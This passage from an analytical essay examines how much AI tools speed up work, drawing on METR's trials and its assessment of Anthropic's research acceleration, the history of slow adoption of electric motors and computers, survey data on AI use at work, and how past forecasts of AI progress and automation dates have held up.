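Such records also have a selection effect, since people mostly give AI the work they expect it to do well. If the analyst uses AI only for charts, a 90% success rate in her transcripts is little evidence of how well it would explain the sales. To learn how AI affects the whole job, a company also has to find out about the hours when nobody used it.

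Randomised trials deal with this best in principle, because the researcher decides which tasks get AI. But METR's second developer trial showed that people now withhold the tasks they least want to do by hand. METR's trials also assigned AI one task at a time, which probably understates the gain for someone who would normally run several agents at once. Still, unlike the other methods, the trials measure how long comparable work takes without AI. When surveys and transcripts suggest a threefold gain and trials suggest a small one, the true gain from recent tools is probably in between, though nobody can say exactly where.

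Company results come closest to what an employer cares about because they reflect the effects of review by colleagues, work that nobody needed, and time that AI saved but people then wasted. But they also reflect new products, hiring and price changes, which make a small gain in one department hard to detect. It therefore helps to look at a company where AI's effect should be large.

### Faster research at Anthropic

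METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to measure AI's usefulness. METR staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. Any gain therefore came largely from people working with AI, so the assessment is unusually relevant to hybrid work.

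METR measured Anthropic's output by how quickly its models improved on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, meaning that models were improving between 10% and 190% faster than before. A 10% increase would be hard to notice, and the amount of extra progress to explain varies by a factor of 19 across this range. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for that lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

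METR then had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that share is right and total progress is twice its old pace, AI contributes about 0.8 of the old pace. The contribution would be 0.08 if the total were 1.1 times the old pace, and 1.5 if it were 2.9 times. The 80% share is a guess, and METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

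Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it could be read in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a fuller, private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

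The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it can matter when a company has promised to act at a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

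The estimates also show how much smaller a gain can be in a company's results than on a task. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, while its models improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The two numbers need not match, because the periods differ and progress also depends on computing power and good ideas. But a forecaster who had only the code count could easily have overestimated the acceleration fourfold.

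METR's evidence still best supports a real acceleration of about a factor of two, at least for well-specified tasks that a computer or an AI model can grade. The acceleration may have been smaller for messy tasks. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR had to measure the company's progress largely through benchmarks, and most employers don't have a benchmark for what they produce.

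## How long does it take workplaces to benefit from a useful tool?

The adoption lag is the time between when a tool can help and when people use it widely and well. For electricity and computers, the lag lasted decades. Anthropic builds its own AI models and employs people who know how to use them, so few companies could put AI to work faster, and most workplaces take longer.

### Electric motors

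Power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They didn't supply half until about 1920. The economist Paul David tried to explain the delay in a 1990 paper, which *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) summarises.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The first factories to use electricity mostly kept the shafts and turned them with electric motors, which saved some fuel but didn't change how people worked. Tearing out a plant that still ran well would have cost more than it earned. It was the 1920s before many companies built factories in which every machine had its own motor. These buildings didn't have to support heavy shafts, so they could be light and have a single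 storey. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, and could alter one department without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same workers and equipment.

The gains were large when they came. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that output relative to labour and capital combined grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries.

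The delay had other causes besides old factories. David and Wright point out that electricity from utilities became much cheaper after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, which gave employers a strong reason to save labour. The forty-year delay resulted from all these conditions together, so it is a poor estimate of how long another technology will take.

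The reason factories were slow to benefit may apply to AI better than the number of years it took them. The supermarket chain's equivalents of overhead shafts are a monthly reporting cycle, sales data formatted for last decade's software, and a director who reads reports on Fridays. If the chain gives its analyst a chatbot and changes nothing else, it is doing roughly what the early factory owners did with their motors.

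### Computers and the J-curve

The economist Robert Solow said in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Intel had introduced its microprocessor around 1970, and the American productivity boom arrived in the 1990s, about 25 years later. By then companies also had the internet and years of learning what to do with their computers.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, model how such learning distorts productivity statistics. Companies spend money and working hours on training, new procedures and reorganisation. National accounts include those hours as a cost but mostly do not count the results as an investment.

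Suppose a department normally produces 100 reports a year. One year, it spends a tenth of its hours cleaning up its data and learning to use AI, so it produces 90. After that, it produces 110 a year. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 22%, roughly tracing a J on a chart. If the accounts had counted this preparation as output, valued at its cost, productivity would have stayed level in the first year and then risen by 10%.

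The distortion can last for decades. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2017, thirty years after Solow's remark, measured American productivity would have been 15.9% higher if it had included the hidden investments that accompanied computer hardware and software.

The J-curve is a weak argument about AI because a useless tool would also show no gains in its early years. Krass cites a 2025 MIT report in which 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. That figure is consistent with either a delayed benefit or no benefit at all. Better evidence would come from checking whether companies that spent heavily on training and data early on had, a few years later, pulled ahead of similar companies that hadn't.

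### The case for a slow spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and changes in how people and organisations work as separate processes, of which only the first can move as fast as benchmark scores rise.

Safety concerns are one reason workplaces are slow to benefit from useful tools. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. After experiences like this, hospitals want long trials before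 they trust the next tool, and regulators may require such trials. Organisations also have to rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for what, which takes time even when nobody objects.

This argument is strongest where a mistake can hurt someone before anyone notices. Much knowledge work doesn't carry that risk. The supermarket analyst, for example, doesn't need a regulator's permission to draft a report that she will check herself.

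### The case for a faster one

An office that wants AI already has computers and an internet connection and can start with a subscription, whereas a company that wanted electric power had to buy motors and eventually a new building. Agents can also operate existing software, so the office wouldn't have to replace it, but in early 2026 they did this badly. Epoch AI's Anson Ho found this when he tried to get an article published using an agent.

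AI can also help workplaces adopt it. An analyst whose figures are spread across five systems could have an agent write the code to combine them, though someone would still need to give the agent access to them. The same job might otherwise wait two years for the IT department.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The price of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. These benchmarks cover maths, science and games, so the rates may differ for office work. Estimates also depend heavily on the method used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists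 earlier ones ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

Cheaper AI helps hybrid work less than these figures suggest, because people still have to check the output. Suppose a draft costs $26.54, the average per task for Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index, and reviewing it costs $86, the average in GDPval. If the AI's price falls 13-fold, the draft costs $2.04, but the total falls only from about $113 to $88. Another 13-fold fall would save less than $2. Low prices matter more for work that was previously too expensive to try, such as running an agent over every contract a company has signed.

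The argument that workplaces will benefit from AI faster than they did from earlier technologies is convincing about equipment, but much less so about procedures, permissions and review. We should therefore expect people to start using AI quickly and workplaces to change more slowly, which is roughly what surveys show.

### Who uses AI, and for how much of their work

Headlines about AI at work often mix up people who have tried it with people who depend on it. The main American figures for 2026 show how far apart these are:

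| Measure | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI at work at all | 50% | Gallup, February |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 40.5% | GenAI Adoption Tracker, August |
| Workers who use AI at least a few times a week | 28% | Gallup, February |
| Workers who use AI daily | 13% | Gallup, February |
| Share of all working hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | GenAI Adoption Tracker, August |
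| Working hours saved, as a share of all hours | 2.1% | GenAI Adoption Tracker, August |

The Gallup results come from a poll of 23,717 employees, reported in *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (Tech Newsday, 2026). Regular use may have levelled off since then. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that a later study by Gallup and two partners also found that 28% used AI at least once a week. But the research organisation NORC found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 22% in four months, so the results depend on the sample and the question.

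The other figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a repeated national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of workers used it for their jobs in May, with reported time savings of 2.2%. By August, the share using it had fallen to 40.5%, while reported time savings had hardly changed, at 2.1%. A smaller dip in use in late 2024 reversed within months, so the later fall may be mostly noise.

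If AI took up 5.3% of working hours and saved another 2.1%, the same work would have taken 7.4% without it. People were therefore about 1.4 times as fast during the hours when they used AI. This is far below the threefold gain that METR's technical workers reported, but it covers ordinary employees in every kind of job. The national saving is therefore small mainly because people use AI for so few of their hours. Tripling those hours at the same speed would save about as much time as a much better model that tripled everyone's present savings.

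AI use varies a lot even among people in the same job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found workers using AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of the workers used it. Some of the non-users may have tried it and stopped for good reason. But when one accountant uses AI every day and another never does, the quality of the model is unlikely to be the only reason the second doesn't use it.

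Companies seem further along than their employees in adopting AI if the only question is whether they use it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about 70% of their firms used AI. A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its claims department around AI or bought three subscriptions for its marketing team.

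### Output, hours and pay

Eight in ten of the executives surveyed saw no effect on employment or productivity, but they would struggle to notice a 2% saving in working time spread across hundreds of people.

The best evidence on hours and pay comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to administrative records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average changes of more than a couple of per cent. The workers may have used the time for other tasks, done the same work more carefully or taken longer breaks. The surveys ended in 2024, before most people had access to useful agents, so a repeat of the study might find larger effects.

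Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that generative AI was saving 1.6% of American working hours, according to AI CERTs' *Fed Study Finds GenAI Savings Boost 1.3% U.S. Productivity*. They estimated that this could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT came out. The productivity estimate uses an economic model to convert workers' own reports of time saved into output, so it can't confirm that output rose.

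National statistics can't yet confirm the benefit either. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that AI saved 1.4% of working hours in late 2024. An increase to 2.1% by August 2026 is about 0.4 percentage points a year. If people turned every saved minute into output, AI would have added roughly that much to annual productivity growth. American labour productivity has grown by about 2% a year on average since the 1940s, but that rate often changes by more than a percentage point from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. A single year's growth is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is working.

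### One forecast, three adoption speeds

New tools often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant remain. Imagine a tool that becomes useful to an occupation in 2026, when 2% of its members use it well. If *T* is the number of years until half of them do, a simple S-curve gives the share after *t* years:

share = 1 / (1 + 49^(1 − *t*/*T*))

The three columns below use invented values of *T*:

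| Year | Half in 3 years | Half in 8 years | Half in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2028 | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| 2030 | 79% | 13% | 5% |
| 2034 | over 99% | 50% | 14% |
| 2041 | over 99% | 97% | 50% |

Suppose the tool saves each user 10% of their hours, and an economist can detect the effect once the occupation as a whole saves 2%, which happens when a fifth of its members use the tool. The economist would detect the effect in about 2028, 2031 or 2036, even though the forecast of the tool's ability was exactly right in all three cases. If that forecast had been wrong by a year, each date would have moved by only a year.

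Suppose each new user loses a tenth of a year's hours to learning the tool and reorganising her work. In the three-year case, so many people start at once that the occupation loses slightly more time than it saves in each of the first two years, and comes out ahead in the third. In the eight-year case, it gains a little from the start. Fast adoption can therefore make early productivity statistics look worse than slow adoption does, and an economist looking at the fast case in 2028 might conclude that the tool had failed.

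The three-year column is close to how long people took to try AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a little over three years later half of American employees used AI at work at least occasionally. Adoption looks slower when measured by working hours. If AI could usefully assist 30% of all hours, the present 5.3% is about 18% of that ceiling, and an S-curve that began at 2% of the ceiling when ChatGPT came out would reach the halfway point in early 2029, after about six years. If AI could assist 60% of hours, the halfway point would come in 2032, after more than nine years. Nobody knows the ceiling, which rises as models improve, but eight years is a more realistic guess than three for the spread of heavy use.

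A real tool would also improve as it spread. Someone who starts in 2030 gets the 2030 model, so the total saving can grow faster than the number of users. People who disliked an early version may also try again once the models are better.

### Gains that stay with one person

Individual use tends to come first, and the employer may not notice it. An employee can change her own habits in an afternoon, while a new process needs the agreement of everyone it affects. If the analyst finishes her report on Tuesday instead of Thursday, the director still reads it on Friday. The analyst might not tell her manager about the two days she saved, because she could reasonably expect to be given more work or asked whether company policy allowed her to upload the sales figures. The chain's records would then show no change.

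*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which frequent users of AI said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration. People can speed up searching and writing without asking anyone. To gain from the analyst's extra two days, the chain would have to change something shared. It could move to weekly reports, let store managers query the data themselves, or have her cover a second region.

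There are signs that AI is starting to change how work is divided between people. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans whether AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten tasks, most often analysing data. This might show up in a company's accounts as lower spending on contractors. Employers' choices also seem to matter. In a March survey, Epoch AI found that people whose employer paid for their AI subscription were far more likely to use it for work than people on free versions. Some of that gap must arise because employers buy subscriptions for the people who need them most.

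### Law, medicine and finance

Professionals in these fields are responsible for the work they sign, even if software drafted it. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented, and the embarrassment probably hurt them more than the fine. A lawyer who knows about such cases will check every citation even if the AI's error rate has since fallen a hundredfold, so her review time falls much more slowly than the risk. If a rule requires a full human review of every document, review time will limit her speed however good the AI becomes.

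Confidentiality limits what professionals can give an AI tool. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that might learn from it. American hospitals need a privacy agreement with any outside company that handles patient records for them. Brokers have to keep records of their business communications, which may include what their staff type into a chatbot. A professional who leaves out sensitive details to avoid these problems will probably get a worse draft.

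Lawyers who bill by the hour have a further reason to hesitate, because under the same guidance they can charge only for the time they actually work. If AI cuts a ten-hour job to four, the client saves money and the firm loses six hours of fees, unless it switches to fixed prices or finds more clients. Such a firm may buy AI tools mainly to look up to date.

A hospital that spends nine months testing a model before approving it for its doctors will always be at least nine months behind. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the newest model by then will have a horizon between five and six times as long as that of the model the hospital has just approved. The hospital could shorten the delay by approving a type of use, such as drafting referral letters that a doctor must sign, and quickly testing each new model on old cases. It would still need the full trial for uses where nobody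 checks the output before it reaches a patient.

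## What dates have forecasters given, and how have they held up?

Most published forecasts about AI and work concern AI that could replace people. Forecasts of when AI will start to help people are rarer and harder to score, because a little help is difficult to tell from none. A forecast date for replacement implies a latest date for help, since AI that can do an analyst's whole job by 2028 must be able to help her by then. But help could come much earlier than replacement, and someone who expects full automation in 2040 may well think AI already helps her.

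### Licklider's fifteen years

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) expected people and computers to form a close partnership. People would set the goals, ask the questions and judge the results, and computers would do the searching, calculating and plotting in between.

Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957, though he admitted that one person was an inadequate sample. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. If a computer had done all of his preparation instantly, he would have worked about 6.7 times as fast (1/0.15).

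Licklider based his dates on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He allowed five years to develop the human-computer partnership, which left 15 to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Computers that responded to a user within seconds were running by the mid-1960s, so Licklider's five-year estimate held up fairly well for the equipment. His estimate of 15 years for using them was too short, since people have worked with computers in roughly this way for 61 years, counting from 1965. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, notes that the research Licklider cited must have felt like rapid progress at the time, but turned out not to be. Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years was almost impossible to get wrong, but it reflected what anyone knew more fairly than the single figure did.

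### Infante's couple of years

*When Will AI Transform the Economy?*, the essay with the translation firm, dates from about 2025. Infante uses METR's trend, which first appeared in March of that year, and puts Waymo's 2010 demonstration drives a decade and a half in the past. He expects hybrid work to bring at least a small benefit in most knowledge work "within a couple of years", which means by about 2027. The argument depends on four premises:

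| Premise | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The length of task that models complete half the time doubles about twice a year | Too slow; METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months |
| AI starts to be worth using at about 50% accuracy | Reasonable for long tasks that are quick to check, too low where checking is slow or errors are costly |
| AI is weaker at other work than at METR's tasks, but improves at a similar rate | Unsettled; operating software through a screen kept pace up to February, but work that needs judgment may not have |
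| People can find and fix the AI's mistakes for less than the work would cost them | Often true, though the consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand task missed many |

AI has improved faster than Infante assumed, so the forecast seems to be coming true early for work that somebody can write down and hand over. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of GDPval comparisons. It is less clear whether such tasks make up "most knowledge work", because GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge or on talking to people. People use AI in a low share of their working hours, but that doesn't count against the forecast, which is about what AI could do for them.

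Infante also guessed that within five years, or by about 2030, AI's effects in many fields would be substantial and visible in headline economic statistics, barring a shock such as a war or major recession. The effects aren't visible there yet, but the deadline is still years away.

His most distant date, the early to mid-2030s, is for AI that does a large share of multi-hour knowledge tasks with 99% reliability. He took it from a graph by LDJ, an online commentator who extended METR's trend to higher success rates, and he warned readers not to rely on it much. A simple calculation gives a similar date. GPT-5's 50% horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes. If its success rate fell with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's did, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about four seconds, which agrees with Infante's remark that models could reliably do most tasks of a few seconds.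 Getting from four seconds to four hours takes just under 12 doublings, which at two a year would take until mid-2031. Infante also allows for benchmarks overstating AI's abilities, which would push the date later.

The same calculation from the 40-hour horizon of November 2026 gives these dates for a four-hour task at 99%:

| Curve | 99% horizon now | Four hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Four hours, doubling every 7 months |
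|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 35 minutes | September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| METR's curve | about 1 minute | March 2029 | May 2031 |

AI might reach the same level on messy office work a year or two later. Infante's forecast of the early 2030s now falls at the late end of the range. The choice of curve still changes the date by up to three years, so none of these dates is reliable enough to plan around.

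### What surveys ask

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the expectations of American adults with those of Anthropic's staff. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of what they do now. Only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs.

The 80% threshold makes this a question about near-total automation. A worker who expects AI to do half her job is counted in the other 95%, along with one who expects it to do nothing. A question about present use is more relevant to hybrid work. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for tasks that suit it to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff sell AI and believe in it, which may bias their answers, but they also write a lot of code and have had more practice with the best models.

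Anthropic's economists also asked the public about the wider economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the economic effects of modest, substantial and extreme progress by 2030. The median American's answers fitted the substantial scenario, in which AI raises GDP by 8% and reduces employment in cognitive work by 4%. So a typical respondent expects most people who do cognitive work to still be doing it in 2030, presumably with a good deal of AI.

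Surveys of experts have mostly asked about full automation, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and others when unaided machines could do so for every task. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2116 for occupations and by 2047 for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but they were 69 years apart. The respondents were also very unsure, giving a 10% chance for tasks as early as 2027.

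The same survey asked about particular tasks, and the researchers gave at least an even chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. By March 2026, according to Cotra, agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The compiler was imperfect, but it would have taken people weeks or months to write. A payment site is a much smaller job, so the researchers' date was probably too late.

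### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year, a prediction that is unusually easy to score. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Recent progress had been faster than that trend, so Cotra set a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

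Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with a horizon of around 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks after another ten months, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

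METR's November update put the newest models at about 40 hours, a working week. If that is right, the January median was too low by 0.7 doublings, or less than three months of progress at the recent rate, and the March guess was too high by 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months. Cotra was right that the first forecast was too cautious, but the revised one seems to have missed by more.

The range of 20 to 80 hours includes the January median and excludes the March guess. Neither result is certain, because METR added more open-ended tasks before the update, and the horizon might be longer on the older kind of task. A few weeks of the year also remain.

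### Too slow or too fast?

Many forecasters made Cotra's first error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected the slowest progress. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow. Forecasts by leaders of AI companies were slightly too fast, and Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

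AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 predictions by prominent forecasters. By September, five had reached their dates, and only one of those had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

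These results are compatible because the ledger tracks the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats it as slightly early. The failed predictions also tend to be about what happens at work. A radiologist talks to other doctors, handles unusual cases and takes responsibility for a diagnosis, so a program that reads scans well may help her for many years before it could replace her.

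*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. The scenario was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, and they later revised that figure to 75%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months.

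Forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions within months. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called AI that matches people across the board by the start of 2029 substantially less likely than before. Very fast progress might have produced an eight-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5's was nowhere near that. Six months later, Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved a median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's revised trend was steeper. A single new model or revised chart has often moved a date by a year, so the dates are best treated as rough.

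### Forecasts of money and growth

In late 2024 and early 2025, a survey asked for predictions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior, with fairly short timelines and a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Even so, their median answers were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They overestimated only how much the public would care about AI.

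Revenue is evidence that customers expect AI to be useful, but forecasts of its effect on output are much further apart. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, published estimates of how much AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined). MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that both estimates used the same formula with different inputs. Acemoglu expected a gain of at most about 0.7% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's median was about 0.7% a year, ten times as much.

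American workers report that AI saves them 2.1% of working hours. If they are right, turn all of that time into output, and account for 60% of costs, then by a rough calculation productivity is already about 1.3% higher, nearly twice the gain Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. But workers may be overestimating their savings, and the Danish records suggest that much of the saved time doesn't become measurable output. If workers save only half the time they report and turn only half of that into output, the gain is 0.3%, and Acemoglu could still be right.

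Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise economic growth to 10% or 15% a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but expect long and variable delays before it affects growth.

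Imas wrote in November that agents had improved exponentially while the economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged". Part of his explanation is that forecasters study single agents, while economic change depends on how well organisations can get many agents and people to work together. Few benchmarks measure this. If he is right, forecasters who rely only on time horizons will keep predicting economic effects too early.

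### Full automation in 2027 or 2040

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has given the most aggressive recent forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

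In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Kokotajlo's August model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at under 4%.

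They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that workers report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Adjust the group's full model to fit the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems because they share much of their evidence, and several rely on the same company in the same few months. METR estimated the total acceleration at 1.3 to three times and guessed that AI accounted for 80% of it. If the total was 1.3 times, AI's effect was only about 1.24 times. The February date also usually depends on the assumption that AI already had the research judgment of a median human researcher in September, which is hard to reconcile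 with METR's finding that none of the evaluations its models designed were useful.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo recorded in November, Erdil said their forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI improves the methods of AI research, the better methods produce better AI, and the cycle continues for a long time without more chips or new data from the world. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks this has a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

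We can therefore learn little about the value of today's tools from their disagreement. Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something. If Erdil is right that chips and data will hold progress back, those weaknesses will last longer, and people will be needed for longer to work around them. The evidence so far can't settle the question. METR found that AI had probably sped up Anthropic's research, but the feedback loop Kokotajlo expects would have to continue once easy improvements run out and experiments need more computing power than the company has.

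### How long might hybrid work last?

If AI that can do all white-collar work arrives by the end of 2027, a task that AI first helps with next spring could be fully automatable within a year. If Erdil's median forecast is right, the same task might need a person for another 13 years.

The trend in time horizons gives a separate estimate of how long a single task would stay hybrid. Suppose AI is worth using on a task once it succeeds 30% of the time, and safe to leave unchecked at 99%. On METR's curve, the horizon must double about 13 times between those two points, which takes just under four years at the faster rate and more than seven and a half at the slower one. If AI instead fails at a constant rate throughout a task, the horizon must double seven times, which takes between two and four years. Tasks where mistakes do little harm would get through this stage sooner.

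Cotra argues that AI agents might take over large projects soon after they can dependably do 80-hour tasks. Work that takes a person a year usually consists of many jobs of a few weeks each, so some agents could manage the project while others do those jobs, and no single agent would need to be able to do a year-long task. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. For a while, people's share of a large project could be mostly planning and dividing it.

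A job can also remain unautomated after AI becomes able to do it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, yet AI performs slightly less than half of today's cognitive work in 2030. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and expects jobs to change radically as people and AI achieve more together than either could alone. That joint advantage can't be assumed, because the meta-analysis of human-AI combinations found that people made the results worse when the AI was better than they were. An employer might still keep people in such cases to take responsibility or deal with clients.

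The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because it lacks basic abilities to learn. An analyst who corrects her assistant in January expects it to remember the correction in February. Until AI can learn a job this way, people will have to keep supplying what it hasn't learned.
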